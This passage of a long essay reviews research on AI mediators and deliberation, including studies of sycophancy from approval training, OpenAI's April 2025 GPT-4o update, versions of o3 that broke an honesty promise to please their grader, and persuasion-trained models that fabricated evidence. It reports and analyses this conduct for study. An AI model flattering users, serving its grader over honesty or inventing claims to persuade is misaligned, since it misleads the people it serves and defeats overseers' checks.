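| Six energy questions answered in the briefing | 2.88 | 3.99 | 2.84 | 4.22 |
| Four other energy questions | 2.03 | 2.27 | 2.09 | 2.63 |
| Five questions on general politics | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.76 |

Members of the groups that wrote a statement improved by an average of 1.92 correct answers across the ten energy questions, compared with 1.35 in the ballot groups. Both had started at almost the same level. Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010), in *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, also report that the two treatments did not differ systematically in how people's opinions changed or in signs of social pressure. Writing a joint statement therefore seems to have helped people learn without making them conform.

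The difference is about half a question out of ten and may be due to chance. Grönlund and colleagues tested whether each kind of group had improved on its own starting score, but did not test whether one kind improved more than the other. On the four questions that the briefing didn't answer, the improvement was statistically significant in the statement groups but not in the ballot groups. That doesn't establish a real difference between them, because two similar improvements can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. There were also only six groups of each kind. A single member who knew a lot about uranium could have raised the scores of everyone at the table, so the results of 135 people are less reliable than if each person had learned alone.

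Time is another possible explanation. Casting a ballot presumably takes less time than writing a statement, so the statement groups probably spent longer on the facts before the second quiz. If so, another hour of discussion might have let the ballot groups catch up.

### Reading, listening and talking

Reading the briefing was probably the main source of learning. Across all participants, scores on the same quiz rose by 21 percentage points for questions the briefing answered and by 10 points for the other energy questions. Scores on general politics did not change, so practice at taking the quiz can't explain much of the gain.

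For the other questions, participants must have learned from the expert panel or from one another, unless they guessed better the second time. Grönlund and colleagues treat these questions as a sign of what discussion adds. But the panel spoke for two hours, and the researchers didn't quiz participants between the panel and the discussions because they thought three quizzes in one day would be too many. They accept that their design can't separate the effect of information from that of talking. All the groups heard the same panel, so the panel alone can't explain why the statement groups learned more. Writing may have made people go back over what they had heard.

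These figures also show that a poll that drew all its questions from its own briefing would have reported about twice the gain of one that used only the other questions. Because the quiz came before the reading, participants also knew what to look for. A test of this kind can't reveal mistakes in the briefing. If a booklet gives a wrong figure that both sides' advisers have overlooked, people who remember it will score higher, and the poll will record a shared error as a gain in knowledge. Organisers balance a briefing's arguments between opposing sides, but someone also has to check its facts.

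Neither the Finnish nor the British results show how long people remember what they learn about the issue itself. The Finnish researchers sent a follow-up survey three months later but left out the quiz because people can look up the answers at home. British participants interviewed for a third time, about ten months after the event, had made significant gains in general political knowledge, which had not changed over the weekend. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell think the event prompted people to learn more about politics, but other causes are hard to rule out without a control group.

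Asking participants how much they learned is a poor substitute for testing them. By the end of the day in Finland, people knew more about energy but were slightly more likely to agree that politics can be too complicated for an ordinary citizen to understand. Meeting informed opponents may have made them aware of how much they didn't know. The self-reported learning in the Habermas Machine trials could be just as unreliable.

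### What an AI mediator would change

The Finnish experiment is the closest human test of whether aiming at agreement harms learning, and it found no harm. This is encouraging for designs that ask a group for a common text, but the conditions were favourable. Participants received a briefing, heard from both sides, and had hours to challenge one another. The procedure let them record facts that everyone accepted while they still disagreed about the plant. They also wrote the common statement themselves, so they had good reason to leave out any claim that nobody could explain.

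Participants in the Habermas Machine trials had no briefing or experts, and a model wrote the statements. If people learn by working out together what they can truthfully put in a statement, a machine that produces an acceptable one in seconds would remove much of the benefit. It might still help if it left the arguing to the participants and only edited their wording. *The Challenge of Deliberative Democracy Online* reports that a virtual version of the nuclear power experiment had much the same outcome as the original, so moving the discussion online need not be an obstacle.

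The quiz also tested the people who wrote the statements, not the statements. A well-informed group can still sign a text that leaves out an awkward fact, and a model can write an accurate text that a badly informed group approves. To find out how an AI mediator affects accuracy, researchers would have to test both the people and the texts. They could give the Finnish quiz to groups that write their own statement and groups that approve a machine's, then check every factual claim in both sets of texts.

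## Training language models on approval

Nobody seems to have run that comparison yet, but researchers have checked the claims language models make before and after training on approval. Most chatbots go through such training. Human raters pick the better of two replies to the same message, a reward model like the Habermas Machine's learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so its replies score higher. If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, this training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

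Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), looked for a preference for agreement in data that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They described each pair of replies by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Other things being equal, raters somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs, but they also preferred truthful replies. These preferences conflict when the user is wrong, and what the model learns then depends on which is stronger.

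Raters can also approve of wrong answers because they miss the mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers under time limits. After preference training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were not correct more often.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. Their result is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that some of a model's replies endorse a user's false belief and the rest correct it, and that the endorsing replies all score d points higher with the reward model. Training then changes the odds of an endorsement to

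new odds = old odds × e^(β × d)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who prefer the endorsing reply 55% of the time produce a d of about 0.2. If they prefer the correction 55% of the time, d is −0.2. The table shows what happens to a model that endorses the false belief in 10% of its replies before training.

| Raters' preference | After weak training (β = 1) | After stronger training (β = 5) | After very strong training (β = 10) |
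|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing reply, 55% of the time | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| Correcting reply, 55% of the time | 8% | 4% | 1.5% |

A preference that would be hard to notice in any single rater can therefore greatly change the model's behaviour, in either direction. The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed the belief before training. A model that did so in only one reply in a thousand would still do so in fewer than one in a hundred after very strong training, so questions on which a model already gets the facts right almost every time are fairly safe.

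To test how often real reward models score endorsement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief, such as a suggested answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsing replies had scored higher, and more accurate on the rest. Stricter selection had the same effect in the two-group model.

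A large study from Meta suggests that raters' preference for agreement is usually weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how much each reply validated what the user had said, and checked its scores against human labels. They scored replies from three sets of human preference data: Anthropic's, in which crowdworkers imagined themselves as the user; Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on replies to their own questions; and Community Alignment, with raters from five countries chosen to study diverse values.

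| Dataset | Preferred reply more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Leaving out ties, raters chose the more validating reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Many of these choices were reasonable because the user was right. Validation is more worrying when the user's claim is invalid. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters favored the more validating reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but slightly preferred the less validating reply in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally like flattery and models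 learn it from them. But a gap of this size is about the size assumed in the table above, so it could still matter after strong training.

Raters may prefer replies that endorse a false belief because they want to be kind to the user. They may also favour replies that match their own beliefs, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, and so reward an error whenever they share it. If this conjecture is right, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, which is how designers of AI mediators usually collect their training data. The conjecture is untested, but researchers could test it on a mediator fairly easily by asking outsiders with different views to rate the same statements.

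### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days it was clear that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

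OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when user tests look good.

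This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company published no error rates for the update, and it changed so many things at once that outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The tests' failure is easier to explain. OpenAI used user approval both as part of the reward and to decide whether to launch, so a fault that users liked could be rewarded in training and still pass the tests. The trials of the Habermas Machine have the same weakness, because they used participants' approval both to train the system and to measure its success.

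### Training for warmth

Sycophancy can also increase without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content the same. They trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They then tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

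The warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models, whose error rates ranged from 4 to 35% depending on the task. The gap was 11 points when the user's question included a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London") and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, they did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of the difference. All but the smallest warm model did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so most had not simply become less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

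In terms of the two-group model, this is a reason to expect that shared appeal and accuracy will sometimes conflict. A mediator's designer may have good reasons to want a considerate tone. But the rewritten replies in this experiment were meant to contain no new errors, and the models trained on them still made more errors. A consensus statement is rather different from a reply to an unhappy user, though, and nobody has measured whether a considerate style makes consensus statements less accurate.

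### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model trained on approval may pick up agreeable habits. It may also learn to predict what its grader will reward and act on that prediction. The two are hard to tell apart, because a model whose goal is to do the task well and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. They made two copies of each version and trained each on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the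 task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other read the reverse. (Writing this in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.)

They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
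|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies differed only in the documents, so beliefs about the grader caused the difference in behaviour. Those beliefs mattered much more after further training. The trend was similar across 14 coding evaluations where the conflict was over harmless matters of style. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. When neither of the two preferences was the grader's, behaviour changed little between versions.

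These versions of o3 had not gone through safety training, and their training rewarded them for doing tasks well rather than for pleasing people. The result therefore shows that models can learn to serve a grader, but not how often models trained on human approval do so. The Habermas Machine's drafting model learned by imitating highly rated statements, so it had less opportunity to discover what a grader rewards. The risk is greater for a mediator trained by reinforcement learning to score well with a reward model, because it could learn to write whatever scores well, even where the reward model is wrong about what people will accept.

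When a language model does the grading, its instructions can also affect how sycophantic the trained model becomes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour sycophantic replies, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model against graders told to emphasise such values, and against graders told to play them down. Training with the emphasised values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. But a mediator's designer might well ask a grader to reward social harmony.

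In the same study, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models when they were given a profile of the user just before the question. This is relevant to mediators because they always read their users' views before writing.

### What persuasive models get wrong

Experiments on persuasion are closer to politics, and the researchers who ran them counted false claims. Persuading someone is different from winning their approval for a statement that reflects their views, but in both cases people report how much they agree with a text about policy, and a developer can train a model to increase that agreement.

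*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political opinion, talked to one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and averaged about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. An AI system with web search then checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made and scored each from 0 to 100. On a subset of claims, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

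The models were fairly accurate overall. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | no significant change | +4.9 points |
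| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to use facts and evidence | more persuasive than with other prompts | 62% accurate, against 78% with other prompts |

The first row is the most relevant to AI mediators. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the system wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive, much as the Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts. This selection made the replies slightly less accurate, but training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate, perhaps because many of those conversations came from a stronger model. The Habermas Machine uses both methods, so their effects on accuracy could partly offset each other.

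Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims in a conversation, by about 0.3 points per claim, but falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the experimenters told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. A likely explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones that support its case.

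Conversations with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while an ordinary conversation contained 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive system would therefore hear roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. Whether that person ends up better informed depends on which claims they remember and on what the model left out. The fact-check could not detect omissions, and a model arguing for one side may well omit the other side's best facts.

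### Models trained on a majority's choice

In those experiments the reward came from one person at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the majority's choice. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

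The trained models won more of their contests against the untrained ones, but they also behaved badly more often. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. The relative increase, 188.6%, is large partly because the starting rate was low.

| Share of messages flagged | Before training | Imitating the preferred version | Also predicting comments |
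|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama: misrepresentation in sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen: disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama: disinformation in elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen: disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama: disinformation on social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

In the last row, disinformation fell while the model became more popular. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined by facts such as age and income instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaign statements increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of four cases. So the damage to accuracy depended on the task, the model and the audience.

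The audience was also a poor judge of truth because its members couldn't look anything up. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. In the one test with people, which used sales pitches, participants chose the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time. This confirms that the model had learned to please human readers. But they were choosing the pitch that would make them more likely to buy, and a false detail about the product may not have put them off.

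### Rewarding a juror's change of mind

Wei, Desai and colleagues studied both the damage and possible remedies in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They used 1,221 criminal trials from between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor worked from a fixed list of evidence, which made invented facts easier to identify than in an open political argument. One case was the trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in 1804, after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. The claims flagged as fabricated included one, absent from the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

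The researchers trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them almost entirely for the change in the juror's belief, with a small bonus for replies in the right format. Against a stubborn juror, who started out 10% sure of guilt, the smaller model moved the juror's belief by 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterwards. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, 73% of the smaller model's trials contained false information when the juror started out undecided, compared with nearly all of them when the juror was stubborn.

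Several honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with large changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish them from fabrication, so training could strengthen whichever tactics worked and were easy to find. The models did not always recognise their own fabrications. When the researchers asked them whether a fabricated claim was true to the evidence, later versions made more mistakes than earlier ones, and all versions did worse when answering as the prosecutor. Some fabrications may therefore have been errors rather than lies, though either could mislead the juror.

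Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- Describing acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt helped at first, but under continued training for persuasion the models went back to the bad ones. Their written reasoning sometimes listed the forbidden tactics before they used them.
- Showing the models 614 clean examples before training had the same problem, although examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, left them better behaved than they would otherwise have been.
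- Teaching them to detect fabrications worked almost perfectly as a test of detection and hardly changed how they argued.
- Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each bad tactic cut the number of bad tactics by more than half, but the models learned to persuade less well.

Combining the guidance, the examples from GPT-5.4 mini and the penalty gave the best results. Compared with the untrained models, the smaller model used 72% fewer bad tactics and the larger one 60% fewer, while their effect on the juror grew by 31% and 48%. Training on persuasion alone had increased that effect more, by roughly 75% and 130%.

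Two details make this less reassuring for accuracy. The penalty mostly reduced coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, and had less effect on distortion, which includes fabrication. The same AI model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the bad tactics at the end, so some of the apparent improvement may come from distortions it failed to detect. Finding out would require an independent fact-checker.

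### Whether opposed raters would change the result

Almost all of these studies reward approval from one person or from a majority. None of them trained a model to win approval from groups that usually disagree and then compared its claims with those of a model trained on ordinary approval. The closest evidence comes from Community Notes, where raters with opposing views judged AI-written notes. How far the results of these studies apply to bridging can therefore only be inferred.

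There are good reasons to expect bridging to do better. A sycophantic model can tell one user that a junction is safe and another that it is dangerous, because each sees only their own reply. Shapira and colleagues note that raters can be biased towards agreement with both sides of the same issue. A statement addressed to both sides cannot endorse contradictory beliefs. Populist attacks on the "radical progressive left", which became more common in El and Zou's campaign statements, would presumably lose the approval of progressives. The Community Alignment results also suggest that a varied pool of raters need not reward agreement much, although those raters differed from the others in their instructions and the conversations they saw, as well as their backgrounds.

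But when the two sides hold contradictory beliefs, the writer can leave the matter out instead of telling the truth, or describe it so vaguely that neither side objects. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method that gives the highest reward to political answers midway between left and right. Because a model could collect that reward by hedging, the method also scores helpfulness separately and gives no reward to an unhelpful answer, however balanced it is. Without a similar condition, a model could also earn a reward for cross-group approval by hedging.

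Many of the falsehoods in these experiments also gave neither left nor right any particular reason to object. One of El and Zou's models wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not say. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. If a mediator invents a plausible figure for the cost of a roundabout, drivers and cyclists may both accept it because it makes the statement sound well informed.

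Suppose a model trained on ordinary approval produces 100 false claims, of which 80 appeal to only one camp and 20 appeal to both. If opponents catch three quarters of the one-sided claims and none of the shared ones, 40 false claims remain. That is a large improvement, but half of the remaining falsehoods now appeal to both camps, up from a fifth. Further training would tend to increase that share, because one-sided falsehoods would usually lose the model approval while shared ones would still gain it.

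Another difficulty is that cross-group approval requires winning over people who start out opposed, and the Old Bailey models fabricated most when the juror was hardest to convince. The comparison is imperfect, because a prosecutor has to argue for guilt, whereas a mediator can change its proposal until the reluctant group accepts it. A mediator therefore has less need to invent evidence, unless its designers also ask it to defend a particular policy.

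The hardest errors to deal with are those that all the raters would like to believe. Drivers and cyclists, for example, might both like to believe that visitors from out of town cause most of the collisions at the junction. A model trained on their joint approval could learn to blame the visitors in every draft, with no visitors among the raters to object.

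## Experiments with AI facilitators and groups of AI agents

The models in those experiments wrote for a single reader or an audience of raters. Researchers have also put language models into group discussions, to help people talk to one another or to replace them. In some of these studies the task had a right answer or a fixed list of facts, so the researchers could check what a group got wrong or left out.

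### More facts but no better decisions

Alsobay and three colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an AI facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. They recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups of five decision makers, who had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for an international sporting event. The task was a hidden profile with ten facts about each city. If every good fact counts as +1 and every bad one as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, but each participant's own list of facts favoured Myloria.

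| Help for the group | Groups | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message asking everyone to share | 71 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| A human facilitator | 70 | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o as facilitator | 70 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Neither kind of facilitator knew any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who were not professionals. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, but they didn't make better decisions. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect of GPT-4o could be anywhere from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 7.

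Going by the table, the extra facts may not have helped because they barely changed which city the evidence favoured. The facts that came up favoured Eldoron in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of the groups without help. GPT-4o also encouraged people to share whatever they knew, and what they added was probably spread over all three cities.

The larger problem is that groups often didn't choose the city favoured by the facts they had mentioned. Among the groups with GPT-4o, 63% had enough facts on the screen to favour Eldoron, but only 23% chose it. Alsobay and colleagues estimated how the odds of choosing Eldoron over Myloria varied with each city's score on the facts mentioned. A point for Myloria mattered 86% more than a point for Eldoron, so Eldoron needed almost twice Myloria's score to have an even chance. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if people who arrived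 preferring Myloria gave more weight to facts about Myloria.

The scoring weights all facts equally, although a group could reasonably care more about transport than humidity. Even so, agreement was a poor sign of a good choice. All five members reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 groups, but only 74 groups chose Eldoron, the city their combined facts favoured. At least 180 groups, or 64%, were therefore unanimous about a different city.

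GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it was told to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. A stronger model might do better if it also had the group compare the cities side by side before deciding. Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between collecting facts and evaluating them, but they did not test this.

### Participants preferred facilitators that did not raise agreement

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI facilitators with groups of three discussing how to divide money among charities, a question without a right answer. Each person privately proposed a division, talked with the others for five minutes and then privately proposed a division again. The results determined how the experimenters split a real $7,200, and groups whose members agreed more had more influence over the split.

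The larger of the two studies had 675 participants. Each group did one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that watched for common problems such as agreeing too early. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but agreement had little room to rise. In the first round, the median agreement score after discussion was already 91 out of 100, perhaps because participants knew that agreement would give their group more influence.

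The facilitators did affect where some of the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator watched for problems, and 3.8 points less when it summarised, than in rounds without a facilitator. These results come from an exploratory analysis of nine charities, but both p-values were below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals look more like a standard starting point by repeating divisions that participants had proposed. Nobody can say whether the new allocations were better or worse, but someone who looked only at the agreement scores would have concluded that the facilitators made no difference.

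Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure that everyone was heard. But in the transcripts, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages with one. In the smaller study, which compared three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words in a typical five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. Participants still preferred it to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. A developer who trained a facilitator on such preferences might teach it to make people feel included without giving them more of a say.

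### AI-guided reflection before a discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot before the discussion instead of during it. The final sample of 1,173 people in the United States read a neutral introduction to one of three policies, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three.

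The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to rate debates. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, which means about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

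Opinions moved closer together in all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, the gap between a group's most extreme members narrowed by an average of 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. It is encouraging that better discussion and convergence went together, but the study doesn't show whether either made people more accurate.

The index scores messages on whether they justify a view, respect other people and their arguments, and try to build consensus, but not on whether they are right. In one high-scoring message, a participant argued that searches of footage after a crime, backed by warrants, "do the same job" as live scanning. That is an empirical claim about police work, and the message would have scored just as well if the claim were false. The index also counts consensus-building as part of quality, so it can't serve as an independent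 check on what is lost in reaching consensus.

Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. Participants may have picked up phrasing from the chatbot that the model then scored highly, although Li and colleagues found that its scores were consistent with those of another Google model and with human checks on 108 messages. Adding a factual quiz like the one in the Finnish nuclear power experiment would be an easy way to test whether the reflection also helps people learn.

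### Facts that disappear when AI agents talk

Other researchers have studied groups made up only of AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions and information. The agents exchange messages, and the researchers can control exactly what each one knows at the start and track what happens to that information.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a system called DelibTrace to do this. They used 1,044 controversial news stories and 710 moral disputes from Reddit, such as whether someone would be wrong to let a careless partner miss their holiday by not renewing a passport. The procedure had four steps:

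1. GPT-5 split the background of each dispute into atomic facts, which are short statements that a reader could verify separately. It marked a fact as critical if it could affect the answer. A news story had about 16 facts, of which eight were critical.
2. GPT-5 sorted the facts into four overlapping sets. Each agent received one set and a starting position of yes or no.
3. Each agent wrote an opening post that used its facts. In each of three further rounds, it read other agents' posts and wrote a new paragraph with its updated view.
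4. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the posts still contained and which side each agent took.

With each round, the agents took more similar positions and mentioned fewer facts. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after the third round. In the "open" arrangement, agents read everyone else's posts, and in the "chain" they read only their neighbours'.

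| Model | News, open | News, chain | Moral disputes, open | Moral disputes, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2% | 27.3% | 46.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8% | 63.2% | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71.5% | 70.9% | 78.3% | 78.1% |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 72%, comes from GPT-4.1 discussing news. The other two models lost about 22% to 38%. GPT-4.1 seems to be unusually terse. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

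### Whether an unrepeated fact is really lost

DelibTrace counts a fact as lost if nobody repeats it. That would be unfair in a human conversation, because people don't restate everything they remember each time they speak. The instructions also asked for a single paragraph, which leaves little room to cover eight critical facts and reply to everyone else.

Two details of the experiment make the measure more reasonable than it looks. The researchers instructed agents to keep their known facts and the details of the event as far as possible, so an agent that dropped them failed to follow instructions. In the later rounds, each agent's prompt contained its own previous post and the posts it had received, but not its original list of facts, so no agent could recover a fact once it had disappeared from all the posts. The loss is therefore partly due to the design, and a developer could probably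 prevent much of it by keeping the list in every prompt.

Wan and colleagues also ran a control in which agents rewrote their posts three times without reading anyone else's. GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the critical facts on news in this control, compared with 67.8% in an open discussion. Repeated rewriting therefore explains less than a third of the loss. The rest came from interaction, which also left agents less space for their own facts because they had other posts to answer.

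A second measure in the paper is harder to defend because it counts some learning as loss. It compares the facts each agent ended with to those it started with, and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent began with six facts and ended with two of them plus one it had learned from others. It scored 2/7, or 29%, although it had kept 2/6, or 33%, of its original facts. An agent that kept all six facts and learned six more would score only 50%. This problem affects the reported losses of 60 to 85% for individual agents, but not the figures in the table, because the group as a whole starts with all the facts.

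The losses seem to matter, since GPT-5 judged that even the facts remaining somewhere in the group would give a seriously misleading picture in 58% of the news stories and 65% of the moral disputes. The surviving facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones, so the discussions lost accuracy through vagueness as well as omission. Both these judgements and the labels of which facts are critical come from a model. The labels matched human annotators' choices about 77% of the time.

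Another test casts doubt on the idea that the agents dropped facts in order to agree. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents disagreed much more at the end but mentioned about as many facts as before. In this setting, the agents mostly seem to have lost facts by compressing what they read.

Mixing models may not help much either. On news, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT models. Wan and colleagues conclude that diversity slows the loss of facts. But the three models' separate results in open discussion average 56%, so most of the improvement may come from replacing terse models with wordier ones.

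### AI groups that agree more often than people

If agents agree too readily, their unanimity is a poor guide to what people would conclude. Shao (2026) tested this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* by re-running 100 human discussions with AI agents. The people had worked in groups on the Wason card task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people get this wrong at first. The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, since only a card with both would break the rule.

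Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. This prevented the model from solving the puzzle at the start. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

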